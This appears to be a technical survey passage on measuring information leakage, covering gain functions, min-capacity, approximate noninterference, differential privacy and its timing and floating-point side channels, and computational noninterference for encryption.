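In 2012, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, made the attacker's goal an explicit part of the definition. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of making guess w when the secret is x. Before the program runs, the attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain:

V_g before = the maximum over w of Σ π(x) × g(w, x),

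where π is the prior and the sum runs over all secrets x. After each observation, the attacker chooses again using the posterior. V_g after is the average of these best gains, weighted by how likely each observation is, and g-leakage is log₂(V_g after / V_g before). If the gain is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

An attacker may want only part of the secret, such as the last three bits of `h`. Low bits always reveals them. Divisible reveals them only when they are all zero. Otherwise it leaves seven equally likely possibilities, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 1/8 + (7/8) × (1/7) = 1/4. For this goal, Low bits leaks more than Divisible, so the ranking differs from the one for guessing all of `h`.

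Smith also considered a program that reveals everything except the last three bits, here called High bits. The table gives the attacker's chance of success against a uniform 64-bit secret for three goals:

| Goal | No observation | Divisible | Low bits | High bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name `h` in one guess | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 1/8 + 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 1/8 |
| Name the last three bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Name `h` within eight guesses | 2⁻⁶¹ | about 1/8 | 2⁻⁵² | 1 |

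Each program is the most dangerous for one of the goals. Divisible and High bits have almost the same min-entropy leakage, but a system that locks an account after one wrong guess needs different protection from one that allows eight.

Penalties for wrong guesses also matter. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may decline to guess. After High bits runs, any guess is wrong seven times in eight, so the attacker does best to decline and gains nothing. After Divisible runs, the attacker can tell when the secret is exposed, guesses only then, and gains 1/8 on average.

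*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) generalises the idea differently, by applying a gain function to the probability of guessing correctly.

### Ratios and differences

A ratio can hide how much an attacker gains. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a database with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user.

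- If the attacker wants the entire database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰.
- If any one user's password will do, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1.

V_g increases by a factor of 2¹⁰ in both cases, so g-leakage is 10 bits in each. The absolute increase is negligible in the first case and about 0.999 in the second. Additive leakage, which is V_g after the observation minus V_g before it, distinguishes the two. If gains are in dollars, additive leakage is also the most that a rational attacker would pay for the observation.

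Differences can mislead too. Alvim and colleagues note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is 0.3 in both cases. For a fixed prior and goal, however, ratios and differences always rank two programs the same way, because V_g before the run is the same for both programs and only V_g after it can differ.

### Bounds for every attacker

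A designer rarely knows the attacker's prior or goal. Min-capacity avoids having to guess them. To calculate it, take the largest entry in each column of the channel table, add these up, and take the base-2 logarithm. Alvim and colleagues use this table, to which the last row adds the column maxima:

| Secret | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
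| x₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Largest entry | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The maxima add up to 2, so the min-capacity is 1 bit, although there are four possible observations.

Min-capacity is an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. The proof is short. Write C(x, y) for the entry in row x and column y, and m(y) for the largest entry in column y. An observation y contributes

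the maximum over w of Σ π(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)

to V_g after. Replacing each C(x, y) with m(y) cannot lower this sum if no gain is negative, and the result is m(y) × V_g before. Adding up the columns gives

V_g after ≤ (Σ m(y)) × V_g before.

In the example, no observation can more than double the attacker's expected gain, whatever the goal. An attacker who starts with a uniform prior and wants to guess the secret reaches this limit, because the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

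The condition on gains is necessary. In the game with penalties, the attacker's best expected gain is 0 before seeing anything and 1/8 after Divisible, and multiplying 0 by a finite factor cannot give 1/8.

For a deterministic program, every observation that can occur has a 1 in its column, so the min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinct observations. A PIN check has two possible observations, so one check at most doubles the attacker's chance of success. The limits for the knowledge tree and for predictive mitigation also come from counting observations.

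The limit also covers secrets that the program never handles. Suppose a pharmacy's program reveals one bit about a customer's purchases, and an attacker wants to know the customer's diagnosis. Alvim and colleagues prove that the leakage about the diagnosis cannot exceed the program's capacity, however closely the diagnosis is correlated with the purchases. With one bit revealed, the attacker's chance of guessing the diagnosis can at most double.

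But limiting the factor gives little protection when the attacker's chance is already high, either because the secret is small or because the attacker has a good prior. The largest possible difference is harder to calculate, because finding the prior that maximises additive leakage for an attacker who wants to name the secret is NP-complete.

### Safer for every goal

Sometimes one program is at least as safe as another whatever the attacker wants. Alvim and colleagues cite a theorem that identifies exactly when this happens. Program A never leaks more than program B, for any prior and any gain function, if and only if

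> someone who sees B's observation, but not the secret, can process it to produce A's observation with the correct probabilities.

One direction holds because an attacker who watches B could do the processing and then follow any strategy that works against A. The condition extends the earlier ordering of views by letting the processing involve random choices.

In the four-column table, y₂ is twice as likely as y₃ under x₂ and x₃, and neither occurs under x₁. Suppose another program outputs a single symbol in place of both. An observer of the first program can replace y₂ or y₃ with that symbol, and an observer of the second can replace the symbol with y₂ with probability 2/3 and y₃ otherwise. The two programs are therefore equally safe, whatever the attacker's goal.

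No such processing connects Divisible, Low bits and High bits. For every pair of them, one goal in the table favours each program.

Comparing programs by one-guess risk alone can also mislead when they become parts of a larger system. By that measure, High bits is safer than Divisible by 2⁻⁶⁴. But if another component reveals the last three bits of `h`, an attacker who also sees the output of High bits always learns the whole secret, while one who sees the output of Divisible still has about a 1/8 chance of guessing it.

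McIver and colleagues therefore compare programs in every possible context. Their refinement order requires an implementation to be at least as secure as its specification in all of them. They prove that one-guess risk, tested in all contexts, detects every difference that Shannon entropy and two measures based on the number of guesses would detect. The refinement order also allows deliberate leaks without a separate declassification policy. If the specification reveals the lowest five bits of a secret, an implementation that reveals only the lowest three is acceptable.

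### When leakage is zero

In a channel table, noninterference means that all rows are identical. The posterior then equals the prior, and every kind of leakage is zero.

Noninterference implies zero Shannon leakage, but the converse is guaranteed only if the prior gives every secret a nonzero probability. If nobody ever chooses a multiple of 8, for example, Divisible has zero leakage but still violates noninterference.

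If a program makes random choices, zero min-entropy leakage does not guarantee noninterference. Suppose a secret bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and a program reports the bit correctly 80% of the time. A report of 1 raises the observer's belief that the bit is 1 to about 97%, and a report of 0 lowers it to about 69%. The best guess is 1 either way, so the chance of guessing correctly stays at 90% and min-entropy leakage is zero. The program still violates noninterference, and an attacker with a different goal could benefit from the report.

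Min-capacity requires no prior, and it is zero exactly when noninterference holds. Each row adds up to 1, so the column maxima add up to 1 only if all the rows are identical.

### Calculating leakage from code

Real programs have too many possible secrets to write out the table. Yasuoka and Terauchi show that checking a limit on leakage is harder than checking noninterference. Two runs are enough to refute noninterference, but showing that a deterministic program with a uniform secret has a min-entropy leakage of more than 3 bits takes nine runs with nine different observations. The number of runs grows exponentially with the limit in bits, so no fixed number is enough for every limit.

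Even for loop-free programs with only true-or-false variables, the problem is PP-hard. PP is a complexity class that includes deciding whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. Checking noninterference for the same programs is coNP-complete, which researchers believe is easier.

Practical tools therefore use approximations. In *Static Evaluation of Noninterference using Approximate Model Counting*, Zhou, Qian and colleagues translate a procedure into a logical formula and estimate how many solutions it has. They choose two disjoint sets of secrets at random and consider every pair of attacker input and resulting observation that is possible with some secret in either set. They then calculate what share of these pairs is possible with only one of the sets. A share of 0 means the attacker cannot distinguish the two sets, and a share of 1 means every observation distinguishes them.

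In a login check with four possible passwords, each password is consistent with four guess-response pairs: "yes" for the matching guess and "no" for each of the other three. Two different passwords have two pairs in common out of six, so the share they don't have in common is 4/6, or 2/3. With 10,000 possible PINs, that share falls to about 0.0004.

With small sets, the average share mainly reflects how many secrets are affected, and with large sets, it mainly reflects how much leaks about each. Min-entropy leakage combines the two, so it barely distinguishes Divisible from High bits. When each set contains a single secret, the average share is about 0.23 for Divisible, because two random secrets both produce the output 1 about 77% of the time. For High bits it is almost exactly 1.

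The method does not require the distribution of the attacker's inputs. Zhou and colleagues applied it to real code. They measured how much the size of auto-complete responses reveals about encrypted search queries, and found that some apparently stronger defences add little protection over weaker ones. They also compared two compression libraries when the attacker can add text to a secret before compression and see the resulting length. Both leaked, but Gzip leaked more than Smaz as the attacker controlled more runs.

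### Estimating leakage by learning to guess

If the source code is unavailable, an analyst can run the program many times with known secrets and record what an observer would see. If there are only a few possible secrets and observations, the analyst can fill in the channel table with the frequencies. This fails for observations such as detailed power traces, because almost every trace is unique, so most columns would contain a single run.

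In a learning-based estimator, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the secret from the observation, without using the table, then tests it on new runs. The classifier's success rate is an estimate of V after, and dividing this rate by V before gives an estimate of the leakage.

V after is the success rate of the best possible guessing rule. The classifier is only one rule, so its true success rate can equal V after but never exceed it. A weak learner therefore gives a lower bound. The earlier exclusive-or example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one observer sees both the random bit and its exclusive-or with the secret bit, and both secrets are equally likely:

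| What the learner can do | Best success rate | Estimated min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Use only one of the two observed bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Add up weighted bits and compare the total with a threshold | 75% | 0.58 bits |
| Use any combination of the two bits | 100% | 1 bit |

The program is the same in every row, and it reveals its secret completely. An analyst who tried only the simplest learner would conclude that the program was safe.

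Sampling error can put the measured success rate slightly above or below the true one. With 10,000 test runs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Testing a classifier on its training runs can cause a much larger error, because a classifier that memorised those runs could score 100% on a program that leaks nothing.

More data and better learners can raise the estimate, but a low score never proves that a program is safe. An upper limit on the leakage has to come from analyzing the program, for instance by computing its min-capacity. Suppose a program processes a uniformly random 8-bit secret and its running time can take only 16 values. A blind guess succeeds once in 256 tries. If a classifier succeeds once in 64 tries, the min-entropy leakage is at least 2 bits, apart from sampling error. It is at most 4 bits because there are only 16 possible running times.

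## Approximate noninterference and differential privacy

Probabilistic noninterference requires exactly equal probabilities, which few real systems achieve. Approximate definitions let the probabilities differ by up to a stated amount, usually written ε. The protection a given ε offers depends on how the definition measures the difference.

### Confinement up to epsilon

In 2002, Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky, in *Approximate Non-Interference*, proposed such a definition for processes that run alongside a spy, their term for the observer. They first fix a class of spies and the probability that the scheduler picks the spy for the next step. Two processes are ε-confined for that class if

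> no spy in the class can make the probability of any single outcome differ by more than ε between the two processes.

One of their examples copies the parity of `h` into `l` half the time and otherwise sets `l` to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. If `h` is even, `l` ends as 0 with probability 3/4 and as 1 with probability 1/4. If `h` is odd, these probabilities are reversed. Possibilistic noninterference accepts the program because both values are possible for every secret, but the probability that an observer reads a given value of `l` differs by 1/2 between even and odd `h`.

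Another example is a cash machine that accepts only one of m possible PINs. The spy tries a PIN at random and gets either cash or an alarm. Two machines with different PINs respond differently only if the spy tries one of those two PINs. Each outcome that distinguishes them has probability 1/m on one machine and 0 on the other, so ε is 1/m, or 0.0001 for a four-digit PIN. Di Pierro and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat such machines as secure, even though the machines violate strict noninterference.

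The value of ε also depends on which spies the definition includes. Suppose process A sets two flags one at a time, in random order, and process B sets both at once. The final state is the same, so an observer who looks only at the end cannot tell A from B. A spy that runs alongside the process may act after A has set only one flag. Suppose this spy acts once and reports a flag that it finds set, choosing flag 1 with probability 2/3 if both are set. If the scheduler is equally likely to pick the spy or the process, the spy reports flag 1 with probability 7/12 for A and 8/12 for B, a gap of 1/12.

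A better spy almost always reports flag 2 when both flags are set, so it reports flag 1 almost only when it finds flag 1 set alone. This happens with probability 1/4 for A and never for B. Di Pierro and colleagues show that 1/4 is the largest gap any spy of this kind can achieve.

### Epsilon as a count of tests

An observer who can run an unknown process many times can count how often one outcome appears and choose the process whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. Suppose the process is A, and the first spy reports flag 1 with probability p = 7/12. The guess is right if the frequency falls on A's side of the halfway point, which is ε/2 away from p. Over n runs, the frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so the halfway point is

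ε√n / (2√(p(1 − p)))

standard errors away. With a gap of 1/12, this is about 0.25 for 9 runs and about 1 for 144 runs. By the normal approximation, the observer identifies the process about 60% of the time with 9 runs and about 84% of the time with 144. To keep the same confidence when ε halves, the observer needs four times as many runs, so the number of runs grows as 1/ε².

That growth rate assumes p stays roughly the same as ε shrinks. For the cash machine, p is 1/m and shrinks along with ε. With a four-digit PIN, 1/ε² is 100 million. But each random try has a 2 in 10,000 chance of revealing which of two machines it is, so 10,000 tries reveal this about 86% of the time.

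With real measurements, an analyst also has to decide whether a small gap is a leak or sampling error. In *A Statistical Test for Information Leaks Using Continuous Mutual Information*, Chothia and Guha do this by replacing the secret recorded for each run with a random one, which removes any real connection to the observations. Repeating this many times shows how large a leak can appear by chance.

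They applied the test to electronic passports. An attacker can record an encrypted message sent to one passport and replay it later. That passport takes longer to reject the message than any other passport does, so the delay reveals that its owner is present. Making the chip do extra calculations removed the leak completely, but padding the response with a fixed delay did not. They also found that grouping the times into coarse intervals can hide a leak from the analyst.

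### Small differences that add up

Because ε-confinement compares the probabilities of one outcome at a time, ε can be tiny even when a program leaks its secret completely. Suppose a program prints a random number from 1 to m for one secret and from m + 1 to 2m for another. Each number has probability 1/m for one secret and 0 for the other, so ε is 1/m. If m is a million, ε is one in a million, yet a single run always reveals the secret.

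Total variation distance avoids this problem. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences for the individual outcomes. In the example, 2m outcomes each differ in probability by 1/m, so the distance is 1, the maximum.

If both secrets are equally likely, an observer guesses best by picking the one that makes the observed outcome more likely. This guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions.

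| Example | Largest gap for one outcome | Total variation distance | Chance of a right guess from one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity copied half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| Two flags, first spy | 1/12 | 1/12 | 54% |
| Cash machine, 10,000 PINs | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 50.01% |
| Separate ranges of a million numbers | 0.000001 | 1 | 100% |

The two distances are equal when there are two outcomes. With N outcomes, total variation can be up to N/2 times the other distance. Either distance works for exact noninterference, because both are zero for the same programs.

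A similar problem arises when a checker compares running times. *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2020) considers an attacker who times a program on many public inputs while the secret stays the same. Measurements are noisy, so a checker has to tolerate small differences. A checker that measures only the largest difference on any one input may accept a program that leaks.

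For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds and the program's running times for two secrets differ by 2 milliseconds on each of 100 inputs. The program meets a tolerance of 3 milliseconds. But an attacker who averages over the inputs reduces the standard error to 0.3 milliseconds and can identify the secret more than 99.9% of the time.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues therefore also use a distance that covers all the inputs. Their formal definition averages the differences. Since an average never exceeds the largest difference, the tolerance has to be tighter too. With this distance, their tool sorted 1,154 secret search patterns in Java's regular-expression library into 162 distinguishable classes. The OpenJDK security team confirmed the leak.

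### Limiting the ratio

A program can leak seriously even when the total variation distance is small. The earlier program, for example, reveals the password of one user chosen at random from 1,000. Changing one user's password affects only the runs that pick that user, so the distance is at most 0.001, but every run reveals some user's password.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, rules this out by limiting the ratio of two probabilities. A randomized program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases D and D′ and any set S of outputs,

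Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Neighbouring databases differ in one person's record. In some versions of the definition, that record has different contents in the two databases. In others, one database has an extra record, so the definition also protects the size of the database.

The password program fails this test for every ε. If a user changes their password, an output that shows the old one has a positive probability before the change and zero probability afterwards. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. The password program satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people to rule out such programs.

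In noninterference terms, the database is high and M's output is low. Differential privacy relaxes probabilistic noninterference by allowing output probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^ε between neighbours. If ε is 0, the probabilities must be equal for all neighbours. Since a chain of neighbours connects any two databases of the same size, the output probabilities then cannot depend on what the records contain.

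With a positive ε, the permitted factor grows with the number of records that differ. For ε = 0.1, it is about 1.1 for one record and about 22,000 for 100 records. The output can therefore hide one person's data and still describe a large population.

### Adding noise to answers

Randomized response is a survey method that satisfies the definition. Each respondent privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, a second toss decides the answer. This is the parity program again. A respondent says yes with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one respondent as from another, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

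Suppose an observer believes there is a 10% chance that a respondent's true answer is yes. Hearing a yes raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. The respondent can still plausibly deny that the true answer is yes, but the surveyor can estimate the true share t, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + t/2. If 35% of 10,000 respondents say yes, the estimate of t is 20%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

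If a trusted party holds the data, it can compute the exact answer and add noise once. The usual choice is Laplace noise, whose probability falls off exponentially with its size. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the true answer.

Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, compare two hospital queries, one counting all patients over 40 and the other counting patients over 40 named John Doe. Both have a sensitivity of 1, so both get the same noise, which averages 10 in absolute value when ε = 0.1. This noise hardly matters for a count in the thousands, but it hides an answer that can only be 0 or 1.

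### Repeated releases and outside knowledge

The privacy guarantee weakens with each release. If two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of their probabilities. Changing one record multiplies these by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Under this bound, 100 releases at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 10.

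An observer choosing between two equally likely neighbouring databases is right at most 52.5% of the time when ε is 0.1, but can be right up to 99.995% of the time when ε is 10. The second figure is a worst case. If the 100 releases are all noisy versions of the same count, an observer who averages them can distinguish two adjacent counts only about 64% of the time.

Systems that answer many queries therefore set a privacy budget and stop answering when it runs out. Haeberlen and colleagues attach the budget to the database rather than to each user, because users may share their answers.

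Processing the output afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee. Suppose an observer applies a function g to the output. The result falls in a set S exactly when the output falls in the set of values that g maps into S, and the definition already covers that set. The guarantee therefore holds even if the observer has unlimited computing power.

The differential privacy guarantee also holds whatever the observer already knows. By Bayes' rule, the odds of D against D′ after seeing an output are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of that output's probabilities under D and D′. The definition limits this ratio to e^ε, so an output can increase the odds by at most that factor. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, gives this bound as an equivalent form of the definition. As with the limits on g-leakage for every prior, the designer does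 not have to guess what the attacker believes. The guarantee covers even an attacker who knows every record except one, although it does not prevent inferences about a person from facts about the population.

### Queries that signal through time

All of this assumes that the observer sees only the stated output. In 2011, Haeberlen and colleagues showed how this assumption failed in PINQ and Airavat, two systems that let outsiders run their own code on private databases. A query could apply this code to each row `r` and add up the results:

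```
if embarrassing(r) then pause for 1 second;
return 0
```

The sum is always 0 before the system adds noise, so the output is harmless. But the query takes a second longer if one record contains embarrassing information, and the attacker can measure that delay over a network.

Limiting the processing time for each row is not enough to prevent timing leaks, because the attacker can make every row take two milliseconds except the targeted one, which finishes immediately. Code that runs on one row can also allocate enough memory to trigger garbage collection later in the query.

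Two other attacks did not require a clock:

- In PINQ, code could set a global variable when it found an embarrassing record and then return 1 for every later row. One record could therefore change the sum by thousands, while the system added only enough noise to hide a change of 1.
- A system's decision to accept or refuse a query could itself reveal private data if the cost charged to the budget depended on the database.

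Boenisch, Munz and colleagues point out in *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (2021) that both systems were mainly academic tools whose designers had acknowledged that side channels were possible.

Haeberlen and colleagues argue that limiting the rate of such a leak is not enough, because a single bit may be the answer to an embarrassing question. By that standard, predictive mitigation would be too weak, because it lets a limited number of bits leak. Their system, Fuzz, gives the code for each row a fixed amount of time. If the code finishes early, Fuzz waits, and if it runs over, Fuzz uses a default value. The noise already covers any change in one row's result, so the default creates no new leak. Fuzz also works out each query's privacy cost from its text, without using the data.

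In their tests, the remaining variation in running time was about as long as the processor takes to handle one timer interrupt, far too small to measure across the internet. The defence makes queries slower, and it assumes a remote attacker who cannot run other programs on the same machine.

### Noise with missing values

Mironov found a leak in the stated output itself. Suppose a system adds noise to a count, but the noise is always even. An observer can then tell a true count of 50 from one of 51 by checking whether the output is odd, however large the noise is.

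The limited precision of computer arithmetic causes a subtler version of this problem. Programs usually generate Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random number. Rounding makes some outputs impossible, and which ones depends on the true answer. For one choice of noise, Mironov shows that the output 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² can occur if the true count is 1 but not if it is 0. The reverse is true of 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵².

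Each of these outputs is extremely unlikely, so measuring the leak by the difference in a single output's probability would give a value near zero. Differential privacy uses the ratio of the probabilities, which is infinite here. The attack worked on all four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time, including Fuzz, whose defences against timing attacks had no effect on it. Mironov also proved that a modified way of adding noise is private under mild assumptions about the computer's arithmetic.

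The time taken to generate noise can also leak information. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* reports that Jin and colleagues found that some methods take longer to produce larger noise values. If the output is 57 and the running time shows that the noise has size 7, the true answer must be 50 or 64.

### Treating running time as output

One solution, which Ben Dov and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to apply the definition of differential privacy to the output and the running time together. *Framework* gives a variant that limits what the running time reveals once the observer knows the output. This lets a designer choose the two levels of protection separately, which is useful because protecting the output makes it less accurate and protecting the running time slows the program.

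A program can hide its running time by adding a random delay before it releases its answer. The designer works out the most that one record can change the running time, then chooses a delay large enough to hide that change, just as Laplace noise hides a change in a count.

But a delay cannot be negative. If a program takes 1,000 steps on one database and 1,003 on its neighbour, a total of 1,001 steps is possible only on the first. The guarantee therefore needs a positive δ to cover such cases, which become rarer with longer delays.

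The method also fails for operations such as sorting, whose running time grows faster than the size of the database, because one extra record can change that time by an unbounded amount.

In *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, Ratliff and Vadhan (2025) asked what is possible with δ = 0 when the size of the database is also secret and has no upper limit. Their method makes a rough private estimate of the size, discards any records beyond it, and runs a program padded to the longest time a database of that size could need. This works for sorting too, but the estimate is sometimes far too small, which makes the answer useless.

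They prove that some risk of this is unavoidable for programs that estimate the number of records. Such a program finishes within some short time on an empty database. With δ = 0, anything possible on one database must be possible on every other, so the program must sometimes finish just as quickly on a huge one. In that time it can produce only a limited set of answers, which are wrong for almost every database size.

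If the computer generates only one random bit at a time, the probability of these failures can be small but cannot approach zero as the database grows. If the program knows the number of records n and can draw a random number up to n in one step, the probability can shrink as fast as any chosen power of 1/n. These results count each instruction as one unit of time, so they do not directly cover real processors.

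### Private data on an untrusted machine

Organizations increasingly process private data in trusted execution environments, which use the processor to protect a program and its memory from whoever operates the machine, but the operator can still measure how long the program takes. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) timed a method for training decision trees with ε = 0.1. They trained 500 models on datasets of three records and repeated this for neighbouring datasets. A threshold of 2.64 seconds identified 29% of the runs on one kind of dataset and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others.

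If the running time satisfied differential privacy with ε = 0.1, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% could identify at most about 0.22% of the runs. The measured rates correspond to an ε of at least 5. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single run out of 500, but a difference of 145 runs to 1 is far too large to be chance. One record has an unusually large effect in such a small dataset, but the definition lets the attacker choose the datasets.

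Kirschte and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that no system can fully prevent timing leaks if the size of the dataset is secret. Their argument applies to training methods that have to read every record, but the *Framework* gives the counterexample of a program that always samples a fixed number of records and then does a fixed amount of work.

For those methods, MammothDP uses constant-time code and hides the exact number of records. The data owners add random noise and a safety margin to the true number, then add placeholder records to reach the total. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹¹, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,000. The margin is twice that and adds about 8% to a dataset of 120,000 records.

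The operator can also try to exceed the privacy budget by restoring an old copy of the program's saved state. An earlier defence, ElephantDP, updated its record of past queries only after finishing the computation, so an attacker could time a query, stop the program before it saved anything, and repeat this without limit. MammothDP updates its record before the computation and reuses the same random numbers if it restarts after a crash.

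Encrypted messages can leak information through their length. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found such a leak in Google's system for computing statistics from users' devices. In their example, the system counts users by app and phone type. An attacker creates fake users who fill several known categories, including Reddit on Android. An internal message is 190 bytes long if the one real user is also in that category, but 217 bytes if the user has Reddit on iOS, because the message then needs a new category.

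Their defence adds a random amount of padding based on Laplace noise. Padding cannot be negative, so they shift the noise upwards and replace any value still below zero with zero. To show that this is safe, they prove that a program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its output is always within a total variation distance of δ/(1 + e^ε) of that of an ε-differentially private program. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, a shift of about 265 bytes is enough if one user can change the length by at most 27 bytes.

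Memory use leaks information in a similar way, because the table that stores the categories grows when it reaches a fixed capacity. An attacker can fill the table almost to capacity and watch whether the real user makes it grow. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomizing when the table grows. They leave message timing and memory access patterns as open problems.

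## Observers with limited computing power

Suppose a program encrypts a secret `h` under a secret key `k` and publishes the result:

`l := enc(k, h)`

The program violates noninterference because the ciphertext depends on `h`, yet people use encryption to send secrets over public networks. In *Semantics and Program Analysis of Computationally Secure Information Flow*, Laud (2001) attributes this conflict to the assumed observer, who can apply any function to the outputs, even one that no computer can calculate. Ciphers protect only against people with limited time and equipment.

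### Why a short key fails the probabilistic definition

One-time pad encryption does satisfy probabilistic noninterference. It combines each message bit with a fresh random key bit by exclusive-or. The message 0110 produces the ciphertext 1011 only when the key is 1101, and the message 0001 produces the same ciphertext only when the key is 1010. All 16 four-bit keys are equally likely, so every ciphertext has probability 1/16 whatever the message is.

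The one-time pad needs as many key bits as message bits, and each key is secure for only one message. If two messages share a key, the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts equals the exclusive-or of the two messages, because the key cancels out.

Practical ciphers reuse a short key, so they cannot satisfy the definition. With a 128-bit key and a 1,000-bit message, an observer with unlimited time can decrypt the ciphertext with every possible key, which gives at most 2¹²⁸ candidate messages out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The real message has a positive probability of producing this ciphertext, while any message that isn't a candidate has probability zero.

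Encryption still violates noninterference if the definition lets the ciphertext distributions differ by a small ε. For almost any two 1,000-bit messages, hardly any ciphertext could come from both, so the total variation distance between their ciphertext distributions is close to 1, the maximum. The message stays secret only because an observer would take too long to tell the distributions apart.

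### Indistinguishable to efficient tests

A test is an algorithm that receives an observation and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of answering 1 under the two distributions. Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can have. Cryptographers consider only efficient tests:

> Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every probabilistic test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage.

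The definition refers to families because the distributions depend on a security parameter n, which is often the key length. Trying every key takes 2ⁿ attempts, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. An observer can try n² keys, but this succeeds with probability n²/2ⁿ, which is negligible.

A negligible advantage also stays negligible when the observer sees polynomially many samples. With n³ samples instead of one, the advantage grows by a factor of at most n³, provided that the samples can be generated efficiently, and a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

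### Two definitions of computational noninterference

In Laud's 2001 definition, a program leaks if an efficient observer who sees the final low values can predict some yes-or-no property of the secret better than an efficient guesser who sees nothing. The property, such as the last bit of a key or whether a salary exceeds 50,000, must be efficient to compute, and the improvement must be more than negligible. Laud criticises an earlier definition by Volpano for letting the observer learn part of a secret.

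Laud's observer also notices if the program fails to finish within polynomial time, but cannot time a run that does finish. The program's operations must be efficient too, since a program with an instruction for cracking keys could break the encryption for the observer.

Laud (2003), in *Handling Encryption in an Analysis for Secure Information Flow*, restates security as the independence of a program's low outputs from its secret inputs. The definition pairs the secret inputs of one run with the low outputs of the same run, and also with the low outputs of a second run whose inputs are chosen independently. The program is secure if the two kinds of pair are computationally indistinguishable.

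For example, let `h` be a random bit, and suppose an observer must tell whether a pair of values for `h` and `l` comes from one run or from two separate runs. With `l := h`, the values always match if they come from one run and match half the time if they come from separate runs, so a test that checks for a match has an advantage of 1/2. With `l := enc(k, h)`, the pair contains a bit and a ciphertext. If the cipher is secure, an observer without the key cannot efficiently check whether they belong together.

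Laud's programs take all their inputs at the start. Backes and Pfitzmann (2005), in *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference*, the long version of a paper from 2002, object that this excludes systems whose users keep interacting with them. In their definition, a high user receives a random bit at the start of the run and tries to transmit it to a low user, who has to guess it. The system is secure if

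> for all polynomial-time users and adversaries, the low user guesses the bit with a probability of at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

This observer is more powerful than Laud's. The high user may actively help the low user, and the adversary may control the network and some of the machines. The high and low users must not be directly connected, and a scheduler gives users turns in rotation, so they cannot use the order of turns as a signal. For observers with unlimited computing power, Backes and Pfitzmann also define a perfect version, in which the probability must never exceed 1/2.

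### Turning an observer into an attack on the cipher

Because nobody can examine every efficient observer one by one, cryptographers use a reduction, which converts any successful observer into an attack on the cipher.

A common requirement for ciphers is security under chosen-plaintext attack. An attacker submits messages to a box that contains a secret key. The box either encrypts every message or always encrypts a string of zeros of the same length instead. The cipher is secure if no efficient attacker can tell the two kinds of box apart with more than a negligible advantage.

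Now suppose that an efficient observer of `l := enc(k, h)` knows that `h` is one of two equally likely messages of the same length, and guesses the right one 51% of the time. The following attack uses that observer as a component:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose one of the two messages, and submit it to the box.
2. Give the box's reply to the observer in place of `l`.
3. Answer 1 if the observer guesses the chosen message, and 0 otherwise.

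If the box encrypts messages, the observer sees exactly what the program would have published, so the attack answers 1 with probability 51%. If the box encrypts zeros, the reply doesn't depend on the coin, so the attack answers 1 with probability 50%. The attack therefore has an advantage of 0.01, and it takes only slightly longer to run than the observer. If that advantage persists for longer keys, the cipher is insecure. If no attack with this running time has an advantage above δ, the observer is right with probability at most 1/2 + δ.

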